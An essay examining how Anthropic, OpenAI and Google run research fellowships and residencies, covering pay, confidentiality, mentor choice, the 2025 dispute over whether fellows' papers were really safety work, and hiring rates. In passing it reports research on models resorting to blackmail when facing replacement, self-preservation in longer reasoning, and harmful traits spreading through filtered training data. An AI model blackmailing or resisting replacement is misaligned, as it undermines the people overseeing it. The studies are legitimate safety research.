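The philosophers, economists, lawyers and other scholars in Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship will work from January 12 to May 8, 2027, in San Francisco unless Anthropic agrees to another arrangement, starting with a week of in-person orientation. An employer of record will hire them on a fixed-term contract, as with the safety fellows, and Anthropic will not sponsor their visas. But they will work alongside its research teams and use its internal evaluation tools, software that gives a model questions and scores its answers.

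Fellows learn a good deal about the company from access to those tools. Someone who writes test cases in ethics must decide what counts as a good answer, and the tools come with earlier tests in which Anthropic's staff presumably already made such decisions. A philosopher might persuade the team that its scoring rewards confident answers to questions that deserve doubt, or might come to see the company's scheme as the natural one after scoring answers every day for four months. Outside fellows are less exposed to this influence because they mostly build their tests with public tools.

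### What the programs pay

Programs that are closer to the company do not consistently pay more. The last column of the table shows each pay rate annualized, although none of the programs lasts a full year.

| Program | Advertised pay | Full-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Residency, 2024 | $210,000 a year | $210,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2025 cohorts | $2,100 a week | About $109,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 cohorts | $3,850 a week | About $200,000 |
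| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, September 2026 | $3,850 a week | About $200,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $60,000, plus the same |
| Anthropic Fellows, economics and policy, January 2027 | $4,615 a week | About $240,000 |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, January 2027 | $100,000 to $167,000 for four months | $300,000 to $500,000 |

Anthropic more than doubled the fellows' stipend in under two years, and the newest rate is higher than the salary OpenAI's residents earned in 2024. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship pays even more, at roughly the annual rate of the Anthropic Residency. The companies probably base these amounts on what applicants could earn elsewhere, and how closely participants are integrated into the company probably has little effect.

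A high stipend can make a participant more independent or less. Built In calculated that four months at $3,850 a week comes to a little more than $65,000. A fellow who saves part of that can afford to turn down a job offer or spend a few months looking for other work. But a philosopher who has earned more in four months than a university would pay in a year has a strong reason to hope for an extension.

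### Confidentiality and the freedom to criticize

Contracts can limit what participants say. A confidentiality clause stops them from revealing what the company keeps secret, such as how an unreleased model did on a safety test. A non-disparagement clause can also forbid criticism, even if it rests entirely on public facts. A publication review clause lets the company read a paper before it comes out and, depending on the clause's wording, ask for changes, delay it or block it.

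Most of what is known concerns OpenAI's residency. Hehir called much of the research "extraordinarily confidential" and said OpenAI could tell candidates only a limited amount about it, even after they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Andrin said he could not have chosen between teams before he joined because he did not know what any of them did. Candidates therefore had to commit to a job without knowing much about the research, which made it hard to turn down a project on principle.

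Secrecy also lasted after the residency. Hehir asked Andrin what it had been like to have such a large project, and acknowledged that Andrin probably couldn't give specifics. By then Andrin had finished his residency and had a permanent job. As an example of what a resident might do, he described a published paper on checking a model's mathematical reasoning step by step, which he said he had not worked on. Former residents can therefore talk about the mood of the place, but they may be unable to describe the particular decisions that shaped their opinion of it.

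In their announcements and advertisements for the Anthropic Fellows Program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship and the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, Anthropic and OpenAI do not say whether fellows sign confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses, or whether the company reviews papers before publication. Hehir did not say whether residents' contracts included non-disparagement clauses either. The companies may not use such clauses at all. Participants who use internal tools probably have some duty of confidentiality, but that is an inference from ordinary business practice.

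Fellows' publication record offers a little indirect evidence about whether Anthropic suppresses uncomfortable findings. The company reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, and some of it, like the blackmail experiments, is unflattering to the industry, so Anthropic does not suppress everything uncomfortable. Of the remaining third or so, some probably started too recently to have finished, and others will have had experiments that failed. The figure does not show whether Anthropic also asked a few fellows to hold a paper back.

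Even a fellow whose contract has no restrictive clause may hold back while a job offer is possible. Anthropic tells applicants that strong performance may show that a fellow would be a good fit for the company, and its own researchers are best placed to judge that performance. A resident at OpenAI was in much the same position for six months, but worked in the same office as the people forming an opinion.

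## Mentors and the choice of research project

Newcomers often get their research question from the same researcher whose good opinion they need. A newcomer who wants to study whether models lie to users may spend the whole program on something else because no mentor had a project on that topic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each matched people with projects differently, and some of their arrangements have given newcomers more say than others.

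### Three ways to find a mentor and a question

At Google, researchers pitched more than a hundred project ideas and the residents chose among them. The early cohorts had about 30 people, so there were at least three ideas for every resident, and researchers had to compete for residents' help.

At OpenAI, the teams did most of the choosing. Speakers in a discussion that OpenAI posted in 2024 said the company circulated a candidate's portfolio during the interview process. Any researcher looking for a resident could read it and arrange a "mentor match" interview. Some residents had a mentor with a project already in mind, while others worked one out as they went along. Eastman said the team had often picked the project before it had a resident, and the resident might join work that had started a couple of months earlier.

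Joining an existing project helps when the residency lasts only six months, because the code already runs and colleagues can explain why earlier attempts failed. But a resident who joins in the project's third month has missed the discussions about whether the question was worth asking.

Residents had more choice once they were offered a job. Those who stayed usually continued their project, but they could also change teams. Eastman knew someone who came in as a software engineer and became a researcher on a completely different team.

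Anthropic's method is closer to Google's. When Anthropic announced the fellowship in 2024, it planned to match fellows with mentors who would lead projects in a few areas of safety research, including scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. By late 2026, according to Anthropic, mentors were pitching ideas to fellows, who chose a project and shaped it with the mentor. All research questions have to fit the company's overall priorities.

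The list of subjects has grown along with the program. It now includes model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to study it.

Fellows can probably shape a project much more under some mentors than under others. Suppose a mentor pitches a study of whether models resort to blackmail when someone plans to replace them. A fellow could easily add more models, or test whether a warning in the instructions prevents the behavior. It would be much harder to turn the project into a study of how developers decide that such a model is safe to release, because that needs different evidence and perhaps a different mentor.

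### What mentors pass on, and who sets the agenda

All three designs use the serial tactic, in which newcomers learn from someone who already does the job. Much of research is hard to learn any other way. Newcomers can learn how to train a model from a textbook, but an experienced researcher can look at a disappointing graph and tell them whether to spend another week on the work.

Mentors also pass on working habits. Kim, who had come through the Scholars program, later mentored a resident who moved into a permanent job. She said mentoring had shown her "from the other side" how much it mattered to keep colleagues informed, including about negative results. It is hard for a team to help or judge someone who works in isolation.

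In theory, the serial tactic, in which experienced members train newcomers, makes newcomers more custodial, meaning more likely to accept their role as they find it. Letting fellows choose their projects seems to counter this, but only partly. A fellow may choose freely among 40 pitches without having helped decide which 40 questions the company's researchers thought worth asking. If the fellow believes the most urgent question is whether Anthropic's own commitments would stop it from releasing a dangerous model, and no mentor has pitched that question, it won't be among the choices.

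So pitching leaves plenty of room for new methods (content innovation), but for role innovation, a fellow would have to get a new kind of question onto the list.

Letting experienced researchers write the list still has advantages. A newcomer with four months could easily spend two of them looking for a question that is important and answerable. Mentors are also likely to give more time to a project they care about. Many doctoral students start on a supervisor's problem without losing their independence. The people pitching also don't all agree, and a hundred ideas from dozens of researchers will include some that their colleagues think are a waste of time.

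OpenAI's residents may also have had more freedom to choose their projects than the matching process suggests. Kim said people there were eager for anyone with an idea to pursue it, whatever their level or time at the company. Still, a resident with six months to earn a permanent job would take a risk by spending two of them on an idea the team had not asked for.

### OpenAI's split between manager and mentor

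OpenAI gave each resident a manager as well as a mentor. The manager, not the mentor, decided whether the resident got a full-time offer. Eastman said this meant residents could feel freer to "look a little dumber" in front of the mentor. They could also ask the mentor how close they were to being hired and expect an honest answer.

People learning a job often hide what they don't understand. Asking about a basic piece of the code in the first week might take an hour, while hiding the gap can waste a month. Hiding it can still seem safer if the only person to ask also decides whether to hire them. Separating the mentor's role from the hiring decision makes asking less risky.

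Residents probably still took some risk when they asked a mentor a question that revealed a gap in their knowledge. A mentor who could say how close a resident was to an offer must have known something about the manager's view, and the manager would naturally ask for the mentor's opinion too. Kim's comments about the resident she mentored suggest that mentors thought about what made people succeed. A sensible resident would have assumed that the mentor might mention an alarming gap to the manager.

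Eastman was talking about questions of skill and progress. The same arrangement might help a resident who wants to ask why the company is doing particular research, but neither Eastman nor Kim gave an example. Anthropic's announcements describe mentors for its fellows but don't mention a separate manager, so a fellow there may have to raise both kinds of question with someone whose recommendation counts.

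An audience member asked how OpenAI set goals for a six-month residency. Eastman replied that "the deliverable is the resident in a way". The company cared less about the project than about how well the resident was performing by the end.

This helps explain why OpenAI cared so little about who chose the project. If the aim is to produce a good researcher, an existing project will do. Anthropic wants a public output such as a paper, so it has more reason to let fellows pick something they will finish. Eastman also came close to saying openly that the residency was meant to change people, though he meant how well they worked and did not mention their opinions of AI or of OpenAI.

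### The 2025 dispute over fellows' projects

In August 2025, a week before an application deadline, an Anthropic employee urged readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, to apply to the company's Fellows Program. The employee praised the quality of the fellows' research and said the program was probably Anthropic's main way of recruiting for safety roles. The post led to a long argument about whether all of that research concerned safety.

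A commenter, Joseph, objected that two of the roughly six papers from the latest round were not primarily about AI safety. One was about inverse scaling in test-time compute, where a model does worse when it reasons for longer. The other was about unsupervised elicitation, a way to train a model without human-written labels. Joseph advised applicants to make sure they would be working on a safety project.

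He criticized the second paper in more detail. He thought its subject, training models on tasks that have no ready-made answers, was among the most capability-improving anyone could study, because developers want ways to do this. Defenders had told him that the method also made models more truthful, helpful and harmless, but he did not think the tests showed that. TruthfulQA checks whether a model avoids common misconceptions, which a model can do by knowing more. Alpaca consists mostly of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku, which give a model little opportunity to be harmful.

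Thomas, another commenter, was not troubled even if Joseph was right about one paper and the other was dual-use (useful for both safety and capabilities). He argued that research often ends up somewhere unplanned and that a few successes account for much of its value. If fellows spend months on a safety question and find something interesting about ordinary performance, he thought it would be odd to expect them not to publish it. He also estimated that the world invests about 30 times as much in AI capabilities as in safety, so a little help to capabilities from a safety program would make only a small difference.

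Joseph replied that applicants would at least want to know the proportion in advance. Otherwise they might unexpectedly have to decide whether to refuse a project, and he did not know how much choice fellows had. He also said that the program presented capabilities research as safety research, which he called *safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. He later clarified that he did not think the researchers were doing this on purpose.

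Most of the rest of the argument was about that word. Thomas said it did not fit a program in which at least four of the six papers were aimed at safety and the mentors cared about the subject. Another defender, who knew several of the people behind the papers, was confident they were sincere and thought the dispute was an ordinary disagreement about which research helps. Habryka, a critic, answered that their sincerity was irrelevant. He said people would naturally be suspicious of "cigarette safety" research at a tobacco company, and that the incentives at an AI company are worth billions of dollars. He thought such incentives mostly work unnoticed, by making the profitable conclusion look like the reasonable one.

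The defender thought the comparison unfair, because tobacco scientists do not usually come from a community of people worried about cigarettes. The defender also argued that if safetywashing were going on, some true believers would surely have quit and said so. Habryka replied that he had spoken to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would describe it that way, but that the company had asked people to sign agreements against saying such things, though it had said it did not plan to enforce them. He did not say whether any of the people he had spoken to had been fellows. He also had the impression that most fellows had not spent years in the safety community before they started.

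The defender then conceded that when he vouched for people's character, he meant the supervisors. He did not necessarily expect junior people who wanted a job to stand up to a more experienced mentor, even if they disagreed.

That was only an expectation, and no fellow in the discussion described being pushed into a project. But it came from someone defending the papers, and the critics had no reason to dispute it. If it is right, the fellows' agreement to work on a project is poor evidence that they think it is good for safety. Much then depends on the mentor's judgment, which Habryka thought the company's incentives could distort.

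The count is weak evidence. Six papers is a tiny sample, and a former MATS participant recalled several projects there that were also "just capabilities", though surely a smaller share than one in six. The same commenter thought counting papers was a bad method, since one paper can matter more than all the others and nobody can tell which one so soon after publication.

### How well the criticism fits the two papers

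Joseph's description of the first paper seems fair. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate, and identifies five ways this happens. Claude models, for example, became more distracted by irrelevant information as they reasoned longer. A model asked to count two pieces of fruit might reason its way to a wrong answer because the question also included a pointless statistic. This is a reliability failure that anyone selling a model would want to fix. Joseph acknowledged that there was also a section on alignment, in which longer reasoning produced worse results on a test of self-preservation, but this was a small part of the paper.

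Thomas defended the paper partly by saying that inverse scaling was a years-long initiative that began at FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit. The record broadly supports this. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) studied tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Several of its authors were at FAR AI, though others were at New York University and elsewhere. The last of the main authors, Ethan Perez, was then at both FAR AI and New York University. Thomas mentioned him in the dispute as someone who sometimes mentors dual-use papers.

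The history explains why fellows were working on the subject better than it proves that the result concerned safety. The general question was at least two years old when the fellows' paper came out, and one of the people who had developed it could by then offer such questions to newcomers. One would expect a research agenda to pass from established researchers to fellows in this way, without anyone applying pressure.

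Joseph was probably too strict about the second paper. The method looks for a set of answers that are each predictable from the others, then trains the model on them. Joseph pointed out that many different values can be internally consistent. A committed believer in astrology might give consistent answers, and training on them would make the model endorse astrology more consistently.

Another commenter explained why the work might still help with oversight. People can label easy tasks reliably, but they may only be able to get unreliable labels for hard ones, and a model trained on those could learn to exploit the labelers' mistakes. Labels that the model produces itself might avoid this if continuing to behave well is the most natural way to extend good behavior from easy tasks to hard ones, and if the method finds that extension. The commenter called both steps sketchy but thought the argument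 fairly plausible overall.

Later work by other fellows partly supports each side. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) treated unsupervised elicitation as a way to steer models on tasks beyond human supervision, which is plainly a safety problem. They built datasets around three realistic difficulties and tested existing techniques and new ones, such as combining several methods. Some of the new techniques did better in places, but none performed reliably on all three. So the problem belongs in a safety program, but Joseph was right to doubt that the methods could yet be trusted to solve it. "Dual-use", the label Thomas preferred, seems the most accurate for the disputed paper, because a company could use a working version of its method both to oversee a powerful model and to build one.

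### Tracks outside safety

In 2026 Anthropic began offering fellowships that were openly about subjects other than AI safety. For the January deadline, it still described the program as designed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent, but in a later advertisement it gave the purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent". By the autumn intake, it was advertising separately for fellows in reinforcement learning and also had a track in machine learning systems and performance, which includes making models train and run faster.

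Anthropic said it was expanding the safety program across its teams because the program had been successful. That explains why other teams would want fellows, but not why those subjects serve the program's original purpose. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Joseph's criticism, and there is no sign that the dispute influenced the decision.

The new tracks still partly address his complaint. Someone who applies to work on systems and performance knows what the work is, whereas a fellow in 2025 might have found out only during project matching. But Anthropic, while asking for candidates' preferences, considers everyone for all the tracks by default, so an applicant who hoped to work on oversight could receive an offer to work on something else. That person would face much the same dilemma, but at least before moving to another city.

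Projects in the same track can also have different purposes. A reinforcement learning project can reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know something, or for solving harder programming problems. Faster training code helps anyone who trains models, including safety researchers, but most of the benefit probably goes to whoever trains the most.

Anthropic asks applicants on every track to care about making AI safe and beneficial. A fellow who cares about this and joins the systems track will spend four months learning from people whose job is to make models more efficient. Anthropic uses the same matching process on this track and named two potential mentors in its advertisement. If the serial tactic works as the theory predicts, some of these fellows may come to see efficiency work as an ordinary part of a safety-minded career. Others may have already held that view when they applied,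 and an outside observer couldn't distinguish the two groups.

### Mentors from outside the company

Some fellows have had a mentor from outside Anthropic. The employee whose post began the 2025 dispute gave the example of a project on subliminal learning, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic supervised jointly with Owain Evans, an outside researcher.

The fellows on that project found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies can also spread this way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, though only if teacher and student share the same base model. This is a problem for any developer that trains new models on the output of old ones and relies on filters to keep the data clean.

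An outside mentor can bring a question that nobody at Anthropic would have pitched. Because outside mentors have no job at Anthropic to offer, they could also play a role similar to that of OpenAI's mentors, as people to whom a fellow can safely admit confusion. They might be even more useful for discussing doubts about Anthropic itself, because they have less reason to take those doubts personally.

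But Marks also supervised the work, and Anthropic now lists it among the program's successes, so it would be a mistake to credit the awkward result to Evans's independence. A partnership with another organization also does not guarantee an outside supervisor. Canavan and Shrivastava did their project through both MATS and the Anthropic fellowship, but two of their three co-authors worked at Anthropic and the third was at MATS.

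The number of fellows with outside mentors is not public. Anthropic presumably chooses the outside mentors, and it is likely to prefer researchers whose work it already respects. These mentors may therefore offer fellows a second opinion on how to study a problem more often than on whether Anthropic should be building the models.

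## Who is admitted and who is kept

A company can end up with researchers who share its outlook without changing anyone's mind, because it selects them once at admission and again some months later, when it decides whom to offer a permanent job. Since it can watch someone work for half a year before committing itself, it can admit people with unusual backgrounds, such as a poker player.

### Tests of skill

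OpenAI set no formal education or work requirements for its residents, but Hehir said at the 2024 information session, which OpenAI posted, that the technical bar was different from the one for permanent staff and just as high. Residents had to know linear algebra, statistics and probability, and to program well enough to work on code they shared with other engineers. They took different interviews from permanent hires, because the standard ones would have favored people already trained in machine learning.

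Hehir advised people whose main research was on AI itself to apply for a regular job instead of the residency, but considered a neuroscientist who used AI models to study the brain a good candidate. Hehir also wanted to see a portfolio, such as open-source code, papers or talks, rather than just a résumé.

Anthropic tests fellowship applicants in a similar way. For the 2026 safety cohorts, it planned a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. Fellows had to be fluent in Python, but Anthropic tells applicants they need no doctorate, publications or earlier work in machine learning. Senior applicants go through much the same steps. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a job site's summary of the Anthropic Residency's British listing, lists a recruiter screen, a technical assessment, a research discussion and a reference check. For the Conceptual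 Reasoning Fellowship, Anthropic replaces the coding test with a take-home exercise, followed by conversations with researchers and possible mentors.

Whether a candidate admires Anthropic or thinks it should close does not affect their score on a coding test, but research discussions and references are less neutral. If a candidate says that the most useful safety research would help governments slow AI companies down, an interviewer who disagrees may sincerely conclude that the candidate has poor judgment about research. References probably favor people who already know someone in the field, since a reference from a MATS mentor means more to Anthropic's staff than one from a physics professor they don't know. The companies do not tell applicants how they weigh each part of the process, so it is hard to say how much the discussions or references matter.

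### Questions about motive

Hehir advised candidates to read about OpenAI's mission because many of its behavioral interviews came back to it. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Few people would object to that aim, but a candidate who supports it and thinks OpenAI is pursuing it recklessly will find the interview awkward and may decide not to mention that concern.

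For the January 2026 deadline, Anthropic said that applicants might be a good fit if they were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, wanted to move into full-time safety research and "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". The company encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every qualification.

Still, the two together describe an unusual person who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe and is willing to work for a company that builds AI. Many people with that fear would refuse the job. A former fellow who says that working at Anthropic is a reasonable response to the danger may well have thought so when applying.

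In announcing its Safety Fellowship, OpenAI said it was looking for people interested in safety questions, and it ranked research ability, technical judgment and execution above credentials. It did not ask whether applicants wanted to work there or mention a job afterwards.

Anthropic's conceptual fellows must be excited about AI's potential to reason well about hard questions in their field, and must already use Claude and Claude Code in their daily work. That excludes a philosopher who avoids chatbots because they seem to make students think less carefully. The requirement is partly sensible, because someone who has never used a model is likely to test it poorly. But the team will be judging how well Claude reasons about ethics, and it will hear less from scholars who doubt that anyone should delegate such questions to a machine.

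Questions about motive may not keep many people out directly, because an applicant who mainly wants the stipend can read the advertisement and write a convincing paragraph about catastrophic risk. Self-selection probably matters more. People who find the risk silly or the company objectionable mostly don't apply, so the company has no record of them.

### What newcomers keep and what they give up

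OpenAI's residency used some of both tactics in Van Maanen and Schein's last pair, investiture (welcoming newcomers as they are) and divestiture (trying to remake them).

Academics and students had to step away from their other commitments. Hehir described the residency as a change of career and asked candidates to consider whether it was the right time to leave "this other passion". She also said that teams knew they were getting "an incomplete person" and had to work out how to fill the gaps. Taken alone, this sounds like divestiture, with a physicist putting physics aside and learning to become what the company needs.

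But she added at once that everyone is incomplete. She wanted outsiders partly to keep OpenAI from becoming an echo chamber of people with the same training, whereas a monastery does not choose novices for the variety of their earlier careers. She also tried to match residents to teams that could use what they already knew. An experimental physicist used to working on questions nobody has answered might suit an exploratory team, while a strong engineer might suit another. OpenAI also designed its interviews so that outsiders could pass them.

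OpenAI welcomed residents' existing skills but asked them to leave their old careers, and some also had to change how they worked. In a discussion OpenAI posted in 2024, Eastman said that a common way to fail in his cohort, especially for residents from academic backgrounds, was to spend too long on the most mathematically perfect version of an idea before getting any good result. The residents who got offers tried things quickly and learned from what went wrong.

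For example, a mathematician might spend three weeks proving that a training method should work in general, while another resident runs a crude version on the second day and finds that it doesn't. Mathematics departments value the first approach. OpenAI admitted people because they came from such departments, but tended to keep those who could stop working the way they had there. This is a mild form of divestiture, and it happened mostly through the choice of whom to keep.

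The habit of running quick experiments is narrow, since people can learn it without adopting OpenAI's view of AI. But it could matter if the same people later have to decide whether a model is safe to release, because a colleague who refuses to move on until the argument is complete may be very useful then.

Most of Anthropic's safety fellows also come to change careers, but they give up less because the program is short and some have been allowed to finish coursework alongside it. The conceptual fellows are the clearest case of investiture, because Anthropic wants a philosopher to work as a philosopher. The Anthropic Residency is harder to classify. Its invitation is flattering, but residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline, matched to each resident's interests, with time set aside for self-study. A professor who has run a laboratory for 20 years might enjoy being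 a student again, or might find the assigned work somewhat at odds with the praise.

### Who stayed at OpenAI and Google

Companies have described conversion in ways that are hard to compare, because each figure is a share of something different.

| Program and date | Reported result | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mentorship programs, 2022 | More than 20 hires in three years | One in six technical staff; number of participants not given |
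| OpenAI Residency, Eastman's cohort | About 50% stayed | One cohort of unknown size |
| OpenAI Residency, 2024 | A high rate, but below 100% | Residents in general |
| OpenAI Residency, July 2025 | Offers to nearly everyone | Residents who performed well |
| Google's residency, 2017 and 2019 | "Many" stayed | Not given |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, January 2026 | Over 40% received offers | Previous cohorts |
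| Anthropic Fellows Program, late 2026 | Over 35% joined | Past cohorts |

When it launched the residency in 2022, OpenAI said that its mentorship programs had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, or one in six members of its technical staff. These figures show how much the company relied on the programs, but not what share of participants it hired. For example, 22 hires would be 73% of 30 participants but 28% of 80.

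Retention figures also depend on when the count is taken. Jonathan Ward had been both a Scholar and a Fellow, and in 2022 he was about to return to OpenAI as a full-time researcher on its Alignment team. A count on the last day of his fellowship would presumably have included him among those who left.

Eastman gave an actual conversion rate, a "50% survival rate", but he was speaking from memory and about only one cohort. At that rate, someone who moves countries for a six-month job has an even chance of being kept on.

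Lazarus (2025) gave a much more encouraging picture in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reporting that nearly every resident who performed well received a full-time offer and that everyone who had received one had accepted. This doesn't tell us what share of all residents received offers, because it covers only those who performed well. Lazarus and Eastman could both be right if, for example, five of ten residents performed well and all five got offers.

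The share of residents kept may also have risen after Eastman's time. Hehir said in 2024 that it was very high and credited thorough interviews and careful matching of residents to teams. She didn't want it to reach 100%, because OpenAI was taking calculated risks on unusual people. A program that kept everyone would probably be rejecting some applicants who would have done well.

By the time Hehir spoke, everyone who had completed OpenAI's residency and received an offer had accepted it. Any resident who had become disillusioned must therefore have left earlier, failed to get an offer or taken the job anyway. Pay or visas could explain an acceptance as easily as enthusiasm could, so the perfect acceptance rate doesn't show that everyone who accepted agreed with the company.

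Google did not report what share of residents it kept. Metz and Liu (2017), in *The Google Brain Residency Program*, wrote that many of the first class were staying with the Brain team full-time, while others were starting doctorates at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford. Two years later Meckley also used the word "many". Metz and Liu also reported that the first class had published over 30 papers at leading venues and had another 18 under review. The class had 27 people, but papers often have several authors, so the total does not show how many residents published.

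### A standard nobody has stated

Antognini recalled that Google's rules for turning residents into permanent staff were unclear. This may have been because the program was only in its second year, or because the answer depended on how many positions a team had. The effect on a resident is similar whether or not Google was hiding the rules.

Suppose a resident in the eighth month has to choose between an original idea that may fail and a place as fourth author on a senior researcher's paper. The original idea is worth the risk if residents are kept for writing one good first-author paper, but the senior researcher's paper is the better choice if some team must want them. A resident who doesn't know which standard applies will probably try to meet both, and will avoid annoying anyone who might have a say, including people who turn out to have none. An unstated standard can therefore make a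 resident cautious around far more colleagues than a strict written one would.

Google's residents had some protection from this because they had good options afterward. Melody Guan, from the first class, had planned a doctorate in statistics but enrolled in Stanford's computer science program instead. A resident headed for a doctorate needed a strong paper and a good letter of recommendation more than an offer from Google. Someone who had left an industry job for the residency and did not want to return to university had more reason to worry about the rules.

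OpenAI dealt with the problem more directly, by telling residents what performance it expected and giving them a mentor separate from the manager who made the decision. Anthropic's advertisement for the 2026 safety cohorts includes no such standard and no guarantee of an offer. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, about twice the share who had received offers. This suggests that about half of the fellows who wrote a paper didn't get an offer, and fellows can't see what the other half did differently.

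### How Anthropic's rates changed

Anthropic has described the earlier figure of over 40% both as the share of fellows who joined the company and as the share who received a full-time offer. A fellow who declined an offer because of doubts about Anthropic would be counted in the second group but not the first. The share who declined is not public, though it would be one of the most useful facts about the program.

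Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety, according to the company's current figure. The fall from the earlier figure may mean very little. When Anthropic published the earlier figure, only the cohort that started in March 2025 had clearly finished, and the company had planned it for 10 to 15 people. In a group that small, one person's decision moves the rate by seven to ten percentage points. The later figure also specifies safety work, so a fellow hired to make training code faster may not count.

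Anthropic had probably hired fewer than 70 of its fellows by summer 2026. By that July, it was reporting that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025 and that it had hired over 35% of those in past cohorts. Applying the 35% to all 200 gives 70, but the May cohort was only about halfway through and the July cohort was just starting, so nobody in either could yet have finished and moved into a job in the usual way. If 100 of the 200 belonged to past cohorts, 35% would be 35 people, or 21 if only 60 did. These are slight underestimates, since Anthropic says "over" 35% and "more than" 200.

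Even the lower numbers would exceed the first cohort's total, which would be five to seven people at a rate of just over 40%. So the program has almost certainly become a bigger source of staff while its conversion rate has slipped.

The publication rate fell further, from over 80% to over 65%, but Anthropic also changed what it counted, from fellows who produced papers to fellows who have published work. Its examples of published work include Petri, a tool for auditing models. The new measure could therefore include fellows who published a tool without a paper and exclude fellows whose finished papers are still waiting for a journal or conference.

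If the drop is real, recent starters and the October 2025 cohort's two-month guarantee probably explain part of it. A larger program may also have admitted some people who needed more help than mentors could give.

### What a possible job does to dissent

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote the August 2025 post that began the dispute over fellows' projects. In it he said that the four-month Fellows Program, along with MATS, was probably the company's main recruiting route for safety roles. He told people who wanted such a role that the Fellows Program was very likely their best bet, and recommended it to experienced people as a way to show that they had the necessary skills.

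A fellowship that serves as a long interview is fairer to someone who has no doctorate and performs badly under pressure but does excellent work over several months. It also gives the fellow time to assess the company. But the fellow is evaluated the entire time, and if most safety hires come through two programs, someone who makes a bad impression in one of them has few other ways to get a safety job.

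This probably discourages some kinds of criticism much more than others. A fellow who finds a bug in the mentor's experiment shows competence, and one who catches Claude attempting blackmail in a simulation produces a result that Anthropic will publicize. Safety researchers are hired to find faults in models, so a company has good reason to hire people who are skilled at it.

A fellow who argues over lunch that Anthropic should stop training larger models may be right, but the argument does not help the mentor judge the fellow's research, and it raises the question of whether the fellow would be happy at the company. If two fellows have done equally good work and there is one position, even a mentor with no ill will may naturally prefer the one who seems likely to stay. A fellow who knows this might make the argument only to friends.

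No participant has publicly described losing an offer over their opinions, and the failures Eastman saw concerned how people worked. But a fellow who kept quiet and got the job would have no lost offer to describe, and one who did not get an offer would rarely know why.

The best reply is that fellows can find work elsewhere. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" of them in moving to full-time safety work at other organizations. It gives no number, and the phrase could mean more fellows than it hired or just many others. Still, most fellows from past cohorts did not join Anthropic for safety work, and someone who hopes to join an independent group that tests AI models has less need to please the company. Such a group might even prefer an applicant who had challenged Anthropic and could explain why.

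That freedom is only partial, because the next employer is likely to ask the Anthropic mentor for a reference. A fellow can disagree with a mentor and still get a good reference, as doctoral students often do, but the fellow needs a generous mentor or very good work. The fellows with the most freedom are probably those who never wanted a job at Anthropic, but the company's advertisement for the 2026 safety cohorts gave them a reason not to apply.

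Participants who move into permanent jobs can influence later cohorts. Hehir said some of OpenAI's former residents had become managers as well as mentors. Christine McLeavey, a Scholar and Fellow in 2018, was managing OpenAI's Multimodal team by 2022. If the people a company keeps are slightly more sympathetic to it than the people it loses, the next cohort will learn the job from the more sympathetic group. The same process could preserve independence if the first participants were independent and the company kept them anyway.

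## How individually negotiated hires differ

Researchers with an established reputation can often skip these programs. The company approaches them, and they negotiate the terms of the job before starting. They can ask for things that a fellow lacks the leverage to request, such as the right to publish criticism of the company. Being hired this way could help them stay more independent than fellows, but they also tend to receive far more company stock, and they arrive without a cohort.

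### How companies recruit known researchers

In summer 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, phoned Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher who had recently helped found a startup. Meta offered Deitke around $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star. Deitke declined at first and consulted his peers. According to Storyboard18, an Indian news site, Meta then reportedly hired him for about $250 million, with up to $100 million of it in the first year.

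Anthropic advertises a fixed weekly stipend for its fellows, whereas Deitke got his offer doubled by turning down the first one. Other sought-after researchers have allegedly formed chat groups to share offers and plan their negotiations. They may therefore have a peer group before they join a company, but its members may end up at different companies.

Deitke's package was worth about $62.5 million a year, roughly 300 times the salary of an OpenAI resident in 2024. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, also reportedly got more than $200 million from Meta, according to Fortune (2025), and Lazarus put the top of Meta's range above $300 million over four years. OpenAI's average stock compensation is a better guide to what ordinary employees get. Fortune (2026) put it at $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about seven times a resident's yearly salary, though a few enormous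 grants could have raised the average. The largest known packages went to people Meta wanted for building more capable models, so they are a poor guide to what a safety researcher can ask for.

Employees usually have to stay for a set time before their stock *vests*, or becomes theirs outright. Someone who falls out with the company a month before the vesting date therefore has a strong reason to wait. By early 2026 OpenAI had shortened the wait for new employees but had also paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The shorter wait means new employees lose less by leaving early, while the bonuses reward people for staying.

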